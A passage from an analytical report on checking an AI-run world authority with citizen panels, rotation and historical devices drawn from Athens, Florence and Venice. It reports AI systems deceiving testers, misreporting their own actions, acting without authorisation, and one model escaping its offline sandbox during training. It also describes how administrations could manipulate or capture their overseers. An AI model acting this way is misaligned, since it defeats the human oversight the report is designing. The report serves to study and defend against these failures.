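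The theorem also works in reverse. If a misleading briefing lowers each member's chance of being right to 45 per cent, the majority is right only 16 per cent of the time. A large panel magnifies any tendency its members share, so the quality of its information matters more than its size.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a different objection, which would apply even to a wise panel. She argues that voters can choose politicians whose aims they share, and remove them, while members of a panel represent only themselves. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, distinguishes three kinds of blind deference. A citizen may know nothing about a subject, have no reason to trust the person deciding, or have no reason to expect the decision to match what she would have wanted after thinking it through. Lafont accepts the first kind, because patients and voters defer to experts all the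 time. She rejects the third, and she thinks rule by panel requires it, because members often change their minds a great deal during their discussions while everyone else's views stay the same.

Hubertus Buchstein, one of Lafont's critics, replied that members of real panels behave responsibly and feel answerable to their fellow citizens. Lafont answers that almost all those panels gave advice, and that people with real power, and the lobbyists around them, may act differently. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (Equality by Lot, 2024) points out that deference need not be blind if an elected chamber examines everything passed by a chamber chosen by lot. That is a good reply for a country with a working parliament, but a world authority might not have an elected chamber that voters could hold to account, for the same reasons that global elections are weak.

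Lafont also poses a dilemma. If a panel's decisions need not match what the public wants, a committee of experts would be quicker and cheaper. If they must match, a panel cannot guarantee that they will. This is a much weaker objection to Bagg's proposal than to Landemore's, because Bagg does not use the lot to represent the public. He uses it because nobody chooses the jurors and nobody can promote them, an advantage experts lack. His jurors also apply a standard that others wrote. A juror could go to prison for taking a bribe but could not be punished for an honest mistake, which was also true of Athenian jurors.

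The case for using panels to check a world authority therefore seems much stronger than the case for letting them run it. In *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, Lafont and Urbinati argue against giving power to a permanent assembly even for the European Union, whose people share some institutions. A hundred strangers making law for eight billion people would have a far weaker claim to power.

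### Who draws the names

The original plan for Ostbelgien had a single employee carry out the draw, prepare the information and list the experts. An AI-run administration that took over these duties would, without breaking any rule, select the citizens who oversee it, inform them and choose the experts they hear. It might be given the duties simply because it was good at them.

An independent body could run the draw, but spectators also need a way to check it. Modern quotas make this harder than it was with a kleroterion, where people could watch the black and white dice come out. Baharav and Flanigan describe one solution, in which the organisers publish a list of 1,000 possible panels with the names removed and draw one of them in public. Volunteers can count how many panels they are on, and someone on 64 of them has a 6.4 per cent chance of being chosen.

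Whoever compiles the list of panels could rig the draw more subtly by including only panels with many friendly members, all of which would still meet every quota. The Medici controlled Florence's drawings in much the same way. The method of de Azevedo and Gölz helps because, once the quotas are fixed, they determine the odds of every panel and leave the organiser no further choice. The organiser can still decide who receives an invitation, so the administration must not control the population register either. The Global Assembly's use of a public population map, with published code, is a better starting point than a list of citizens that only the authority can see.

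### Who briefs the panel

Bagg expected rival advocates to keep jurors from depending on one source. AI makes this harder. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change the minds of 6,923 people in online text conversations, most of them on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. After Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

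Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. If 20 members of a panel of 100 favoured a proposal and 80 opposed it, AI would convert 38 opponents at that rate, giving the proposal a majority of 58. Human persuaders would bring support to between 39 and 47, short of a majority.

Members of real panels would probably change their minds less, because they hear opposing arguments and talk to each other for days, whereas these conversations were one-sided and lasted about 14 minutes. But an administration trying to persuade them would also have more time, and perhaps detailed knowledge of each member.

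AI's advantage over human debaters in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people had almost no ability to tell which persuaders had made things up.

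A panel could apply this by requiring short written submissions, allowing each side the same number of claims, and having somebody check the claims before members read them. Banning private conversations between members and the administration's AI systems would matter more, because nobody else could check or answer the claims made in them. Giving each side its own AI advocate might also help, but the study did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers can tilt such contests by choosing which positions their models argue, so two advocates from one supplier would not be independent.

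The effects also faded: AI's influence on attitudes dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a jury that votes on the last day of its briefing would vote before the effects had time to fade. A pause before the vote could let some of the effect wear off, but the study took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the fifth month, so it doesn't show how long the pause should be.

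### Whether members can understand the decisions

An administration might make millions of decisions a day, and a panel could read only a few. It does not need to read many to notice a common fault. If 1 per cent of permits break a rule and the panel examines 300 at random, the chance that at least one bad permit is among them is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

But if the fault affects one permit in a million, the same sample has a 0.03 per cent chance of including a faulty one. Catching rare and disastrous decisions therefore requires Bagg's other trigger, a review of every decision above a set level of importance. Someone other than the administration must rate the importance, because the administration could label a dangerous act as routine.

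Lafont's distinction suggests that members don't need to understand how an AI system works, just as most patients don't understand pharmacology, as long as they can judge whether its decision served the purpose they care about. A jury can decide whether a factory met the emissions limit when it got its permit, because it can look at the measurements. It is not suited to deciding whether an administration chose the best way to divide the world's health budget, because that question is open-ended in the way Bagg finds legislation to be. There, the panel would mostly be judging the administration's explanation, which is also an attempt to persuade.

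### Whether members can stop one

The Californian and Belgian bodies cannot halt anything, and the Global Assembly could not even require an answer. Bagg's juries could cancel a decision only after it was made, so an irreversible act would have to wait while members heard the case.

The authority could easily find enough people. If fifty acts a week needed approval, and each had its own panel of 100, it would call on 260,000 people a year, or about one in 30,000 of the world's population. Time is a bigger problem, because an epidemic might require a decision in hours, and people could die during five days of hearings. A small panel on permanent duty would be faster, but it would be easier to corrupt. If it had 24 members, an outsider who controlled a fifth of the pool would have a 9 per cent chance of controlling the third of the panel needed to block a decision. Its members would also serve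 long enough for outsiders to learn their names and approach them.

A panel's refusal has to work even if the administration disagrees with it. If the same AI systems carry out both the act and the order to stop it, the panel is relying on those systems to obey. The act would need to be physically or technically impossible without the panel's approval, for example because it requires a release code held by people outside the administration. The panel would also need its own inspectors to confirm that the act had not gone ahead, since a report from an administration that opposed the refusal would be weak evidence.

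## What the cases share, and which devices could bind AI administrators

A panel that refuses a dangerous act needs people who are willing and able to enforce the refusal. Athens, Florence and Venice needed such people too, and their devices usually failed because somebody had gained control of the people who ran them. The table separates devices that act on a person, by choosing, removing or punishing him, from devices that act on a power, by limiting what anyone in the post can do.

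| Device | When it acts | Acts on | What it needed | How people evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot (Athens) | Selection | Person | A large pool that nobody trimmed | Jurors carried several tickets; bribers waited for the result and approached the winner |
| Names drawn from bags (Florence) | Selection | Person | An honest vote on whose names went in | The accoppiatori left opponents out |
| Ten-round election (Venice) | Selection | Person | Electors shut away from outsiders | Famous patricians reached the last committee anyway |
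| Dokimasia | Before the term | Person | Accusers willing to speak | Candidates could pay accusers to keep quiet |
| Short terms and waiting periods | End of the term | Person | Records of past service and plenty of replacements | Families circulated among the top posts; Cosimo de' Medici ruled without one |
| Promissione ducale | During the term | Power | Councillors present when the doge acted | Doges favoured relatives; councils granted exceptions |
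| Correctors | Between two doges | Power | A vacancy | Councils made new exceptions before the next vacancy |
| Graphe paranomon | From the challenge to the verdict | Power, and the proposer | A volunteer accuser and a court | Politicians paid other men to sign their proposals |
| Ostracism | Once a year at most | Person | Thousands of voters | Rivals combined their followers against a third man |
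| Euthyna | After the term | Person | Written accounts and accusers | Officials bought off accusers; re-elected generals put it off |
| Sindacato | After the term | Person | A judge who could not leave before the review | The most powerful men held no post to review |
| Inquisitors on the dead doge | After death | Person, through his heirs | An estate to fine | Heirs could move goods before the inquiry began |

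Few of these evasions involved openly breaking a rule. People influenced whoever compiled the list, brought the accusation or granted the exception.

Limits on an official's powers depend less on his character than audits do. González de Lara (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of Constitutionalism*, partly attributes limited government in Venice between 1050 and 1350 to such limits. The city left each official few ways to use his post for himself, and also relied on close supervision and punishment. This is promising for AI, because a system that needs a second key to open the treasury cannot empty it alone, even if it has nothing to lose at an audit.

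### The people who enforced the rules

Any large ruling group finds it hard to restrain its leader. Watching a doge took time and confronting him was risky, while every patrician shared the benefit whether he helped or not. One would expect most patricians to leave the work to others and a small clique to take over. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that no such clique came to dominate Venice until the late Renaissance, because the limits on power were self-enforcing. No one outside the group enforced the rules, but dispersed power, complicated elections, term limits and oaths gave the patricians reasons to monitor and restrain one another.

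A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose that a patrician who helps to resist a lawless doge gains $V$ if the resistance succeeds and loses $C$ if it fails, and that he thinks it will succeed with probability $r$. He joins in when

$$rV > (1-r)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \frac{C}{V+C}.$$

If a man would lose nine times as much from failure as he would gain from success, he has to be more than 90 per cent sure that enough others will act. Rotation raised $V$, because a man waiting for his turn in a post lost it if the occupant refused to leave. Clear rules raised $r$, because each patrician knew that the others had seen the same breach.

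The argument fits Marin Falier, whom the Council of Ten beheaded months after he became doge. It fits less well with the few families that kept returning to the top councils. The patricians seem to have restrained a single ruler better than they restrained a small group of themselves. Venice's wealth and its position in a lagoon may also have helped it survive so long.

The people who enforced the rules were numerous and roughly equal, and in Venice this was true before most of the rules existed. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Trefler and Puga, 2013) argues that long-distance trade enriched a broad group of merchants, who then used their money to push for limits on the doge. It links this group to the end of near-hereditary succession in 1032 and the founding of a parliament in 1172. Athens had tens of thousands of citizens, any of whom could bring a charge. Florence kept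 its rules after it lost its rough equality, when one family could pay other men's taxes and decide whose names went into the bags from which officials were drawn.

The cities also relaxed their rules for men they thought they could not replace, though not for market inspectors. The Athenians put no limit on the re-election of generals, and the Venetians sent Francesco Morosini back to war as doge although they had earlier declared such permissions temporary. If an administration ran on one AI system, its overseers would depend every day on something they thought they could not replace, as the Venetians did with Morosini. They could stay free to dismiss it by always having a second system do part of the work, so that a replacement was already running.

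Finally, no single official commanded enough force to overturn the verdict. Falier's plot failed, so he evidently lacked the armed men he needed. Florence's arrangements collapsed when outside armies intervened, French in 1301, Spanish in 1512 and imperial in 1530. A world authority would have no foreign army to fear. But if the same AI systems ran its police, power grid and communications, they would control most of the means of enforcing a decision against themselves.

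These conditions would be hard to reproduce inside an AI-run administration. Copies of one system do not compete for a turn in office, so none gains by exposing another. The rough equals would have to be outside the administration, for instance national governments, courts and rival developers, each with its own staff and access to the records. They would also need enough independent force to make $r$ high.

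### Presidents who outstayed their terms

Modern presidential term limits test how well a clear limit holds without a Venetian patriciate to back it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term ended after 2000. In about a third of them the president tried to stay, and about two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, or roughly 52 of the 234 cases. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half tried to stay.

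None of the presidents who tried to stay in power past their term limits simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents wrote a new constitution and claimed that it restarted their term count, which worked every time. Some persuaded a court to interpret the limit away, which failed only once. Others looked for a successor they could control. Vladimir Putin succeeded with Dmitry Medvedev, but two-thirds of those who tried this failed.

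Versteeg and colleagues find that only one court, Colombia's, stopped a president's attempt to stay past a term limit, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president to stay. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, in which parties, unions, students and clergy often acted together. Constitutional amendments gave these groups something visible to oppose.

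Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2010) is more optimistic. It uses historical data on constitutions and on how leaders left office, and concludes that limits usually hold, at least in democracies. This is compatible with the later study, in which two-thirds of the presidents did not try to stay. Elkins and colleagues credit the clarity of the rule, since anyone can count terms. In the model above, clarity raises $r$.

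Elkins and colleagues also mention a safeguard in Bolivia's 1880 constitution, which applied any change to the presidential term only to later presidents. The Venetian correctors achieved something similar by rewriting the doge's oath while the office was vacant.

A term limit on an AI system would need an equally clear definition of the same official. If a developer replaced one version with another trained on the first one's work, the new version might behave much like a president's chosen successor. A limit that applied to each version separately would be easy to obey and would achieve very little. A rule that barred the same developer for a period would be harder to evade, but it would help only if other developers' systems were really different.

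### Lot and rotation among similar machines

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) compares AI rotation with human practice. Regulators often move staff around so that they do not absorb the assumptions of the people they regulate. The paper suggests changing the versions of AI models in use, the systems they work with and the systems that monitor them. The other parallels below between the cities' devices and AI practice are this report's own, not claims by the AI companies and researchers named alongside them.

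Rotation prevents officials from building up useful friendships. Erasing an AI system's memory between cases would have much the same effect, but would make the system somewhat less competent. Selection by lot prevents outsiders from knowing whom to approach, but this works only if the members of the pool differ. A jury of 501 copies of one model would be little better than one juror. Random assignment made an Athenian jury expensive to bribe, but wording that reliably misled one copy of a model would probably mislead them all.

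Using models from different companies should help, but less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and design.

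Suppose that a panel of three models decides by majority, and each model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If half of each model's mistakes come from cases that every model gets wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong in about 5.8 per cent of cases, and adding more models cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

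Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates, so the figure does not measure error alone. But it suggests that rotating models might do little to help someone wrongly refused a permit, since the next model could well refuse it too.

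The finding still holds for newer models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions to find a way to predict which pairs would fail together. Their method compresses two models' answers to open-ended prompts as one file. If that file is barely longer than either set of answers compressed alone, the answers share many patterns. After correcting for which characters each model used, they compared this measure with how often a pair gave the same wrong answers, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance. The least distinct pairs averaged 0.167 and the most distinct 0.086, which is about half as much shared failure but still above chance.

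An overseer could use a measure like this to choose which systems to rotate, instead of assuming that different brands judge differently. But the relation is modest, and the tests covered questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether models that make the same mistakes on science questions would also share a tendency to break the rules.

Some of the evidence that AI models make the same mistakes is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. But each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident mistakes that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but only on a dozen questions, too few to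 rule out chance.

People working separately can also make similar mistakes, as teams of programmers did in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites. But the paper argues that humans and machines learn in different ways and tend to fail on different cases. A human reviewer can therefore help without being better than the machine. In the example above, a reviewer who misses a fifth of all faults would cut the share of cases left wrong from 5 per cent to 1, provided the faults that fool every model are no harder for the reviewer than others.

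A draw among AI systems could still be useful. De Azevedo and Gölz cite the philosophers Dowlen and Stone, who value randomness because it keeps illicit reasons out of a choice between equally acceptable options. If one supplier had hidden a preference for its own clients in its system, assigning cases at random would stop those clients from choosing that system. The draw would not protect against a fault that every supplier shared.

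### Tests before release

The dokimasia, the examination of Athenian officials before they took office, has a fairly close counterpart in the tests that developers run before releasing a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company saw more deceptive behaviour in testing than it had with the model's predecessor, and in some tests the model ended by giving an inaccurate account of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation.

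Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the failed model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but that it also kept working without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, since a system trained to push through obstacles may treat a limit on its authority as another obstacle. The Athenians also examined conduct rather than skill, though they did not see ability as a reason for suspicion.

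The main difference is who decides. An Athenian candidate faced a court, and any citizen could accuse him, whereas OpenAI tested its own product and decided for itself whether to release it, with competitors close behind. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice for the company, so the test was more than a formality. But developers and outsiders can reach different results. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from testers trying to make it misbehave. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings can be true because the tests covered different things, which is a good reason to admit outside accusers.

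When Athens rejected a candidate, somebody else took the post, but a developer whose AI model is rejected can revise it and try again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Revision may well have fixed the problem, although Bloomberg gives no results for the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. Repeated attempts weaken a test. If a faulty model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time, and the revisions change nothing important, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries. An outside examiner could reduce this risk by counting the attempts and using new tests each time.

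Developers can also release a system while holding back some of its powers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would at first have access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. This resembles a clause in the doge's oath more than an examination, because it restricts a power without requiring a verdict on the whole system.

### Rewriting the oath

Developers also write documents that set out how their models should behave, and revise them as the Venetian correctors revised the doge's oath. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a rewritten version for its model Claude. According to *Claude's Constitution*, the document is the final authority on the company's intentions for the model, and the company uses it in training.

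A doge who swore the oath could still decide to break it and risk a fine, whereas training on a document is meant to shape what the model tries to do in the first place. Perfect training would leave no violations to punish, but Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text, so somebody still has to compare the two. Anthropic promises to publish the gaps it finds, but it writes the document, trains the model and looks for the gaps itself. In Venice, correctors proposed changes to the oath, the Great Council voted on them, and separate inquisitors compared the doge's conduct with it.

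Anthropic also acknowledges that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution. There may be good reasons for that, but the doge's travel rules show how easily exceptions multiply. In a world authority, the specialised systems might be those guarding borders or power stations, so an overseer would want to know which rules applied to them.

Several Claude models and many people contributed to the constitution. Including models is useful because a model may notice which passages it would misread. But in Venice, the correctors worked while there was no doge so that no doge would write his own limits. Applying changes only to later models, as the Bolivian rule did with presidents, would be a poor remedy. A president gains little from a successor's longer term, but an AI system might well gain from a successor that shared its goals. A safer rule would let models comment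 on drafts and leave the final wording to people who could explain and defend each change.

### Suspending a decision and withdrawing a system

In a graphe paranomon, a citizen's oath suspended a decree until the trial, and a world authority could let anyone affected by an AI system's decision do the same. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. Let $h$ be the chance that a decision is wrong, $H$ the harm if it is, $s$ the daily cost of waiting and $D$ the length of the review in days. Suspension is worth it when

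$$hH > sD.$$

If a permit has a 2 per cent chance of doing a million dollars' worth of damage, and each day of delay costs $1,000, a review is worthwhile if it takes less than twenty days. The crown Ctesiphon proposed was delayed for six years, which at that rate would have cost more than two million dollars.

Objections that take little effort to file would be a worse problem than they were in Athens, since one person with an AI system could file thousands in a day. One possible answer, based on the Athenian penalty for winning less than a fifth of the votes, is a deposit that the objector loses only if the case turns out to be hopeless. It would have to be small enough for ordinary people to afford.

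An order to stop also has to take effect quickly. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got round the restrictions that should have kept it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models. According to Bloomberg, it has since resumed training without internet access for the models. A system that made a thousand decisions a minute could have made 150,000 in two and a half hours. The Athenian oath avoided this delay because swearing it was enough to suspend the decree.

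It must also be safe to stop an AI administrator. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* describes rules that Anthropic applies to its customers from 12 November 2026. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it, and the equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to the AI. An authority would need the same arrangement for services such as pensions and food deliveries before anyone could suspend the AI systems that handle them.

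A more drastic device, modelled on ostracism, would let overseers withdraw a system without proving that it had done anything wrong. They might want this power because deception by a capable system could be very hard to prove, and waiting for proof could be dangerous. The objection to exiling an innocent man also seems much weaker for a system that developers can store intact and bring back, although Clubic notes that Anthropic considers Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. The mild terms of ostracism would be suitable whether or not a system has moral status. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because OpenAI had evidence against the model and the public did not yet depend on it.

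But ostracism worked only because a different person replaced the exiled politician. If an AI system's replacement shares its faults, withdrawing it disrupts the authority's work for no gain. Two large suppliers could also make the kind of pact that removed Hyperbolus, turning their customers against a smaller and better competitor. Withdrawing each system in turn on a regular schedule, without a vote, would prevent such pacts. The overseers would also learn every year, before they needed to know, whether the administration could run without any one system.

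### Short-term overseers and a permanent staff

Venice's permanent secretaries knew more than the rotating magistrates, but they were few and worked at human speed. AI staff would know far more and never leave. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the assumption that a company will oversee its AI systems at least as well as its employees. AI systems can act faster, produce more than people can read, and share the same fault across many copies. Companies have financial reasons to check less, and people tend to trust the systems more over time. If AI systems also write the monitors and keep the logs, oversight depends on the systems it is meant to control.

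Requiring a person to sign every decision would not solve this. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so a million decisions a day would take more than 10,000 reviewers. A world authority could hire them, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who must approve each decision at high volume drift into rubber-stamping. It describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities because people anchored on it.

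Anchoring also removes the advantage of human review, which is that people make different mistakes from the machine. A reviewer could stay independent by recording his own view before seeing the machine's. This is slower, so it would suit a random sample and the most important decisions.

If people check a system less carefully the longer they work with it, new overseers have an advantage over veterans, which is a reason to keep terms short. Newcomers also owe the staff nothing and have had no time to hope for a job with a supplier. New Athenian treasurers who had never seen the temple's accounts could still count the treasure. They needed a list that their predecessors could not alter and the right to refuse a handover that did not match it, but they did not need to know more than their predecessors.

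Overseers might use AI assistants, but these can share the blind spots of the AI administrators. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. It often overrated models from its own company more. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends rotating the roles of proposer and critic among capable models, so that stable weaknesses are harder to exploit, but warns that this does not make the review independent. An overseer's assistant should therefore come from a different supplier than the administrators, and somebody should test it on cases with known faults.

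Short-term overseers could probably control a permanent AI staff on narrow questions if they hold something the staff needs, such as a key to the treasury or a release code. They are much less likely to control general policy, where the staff would choose which options to present and write the case for each. Terms should also be longer than Florence's two months. An overseer who needs a month to learn the work would spend half of a two-month term learning, but only a twelfth of a one-year term. If members served eighteen months and a third of them were replaced every six months, two-thirds of the board would always have at least six months' experience, and nobody would stay long enough to become part of the staff.
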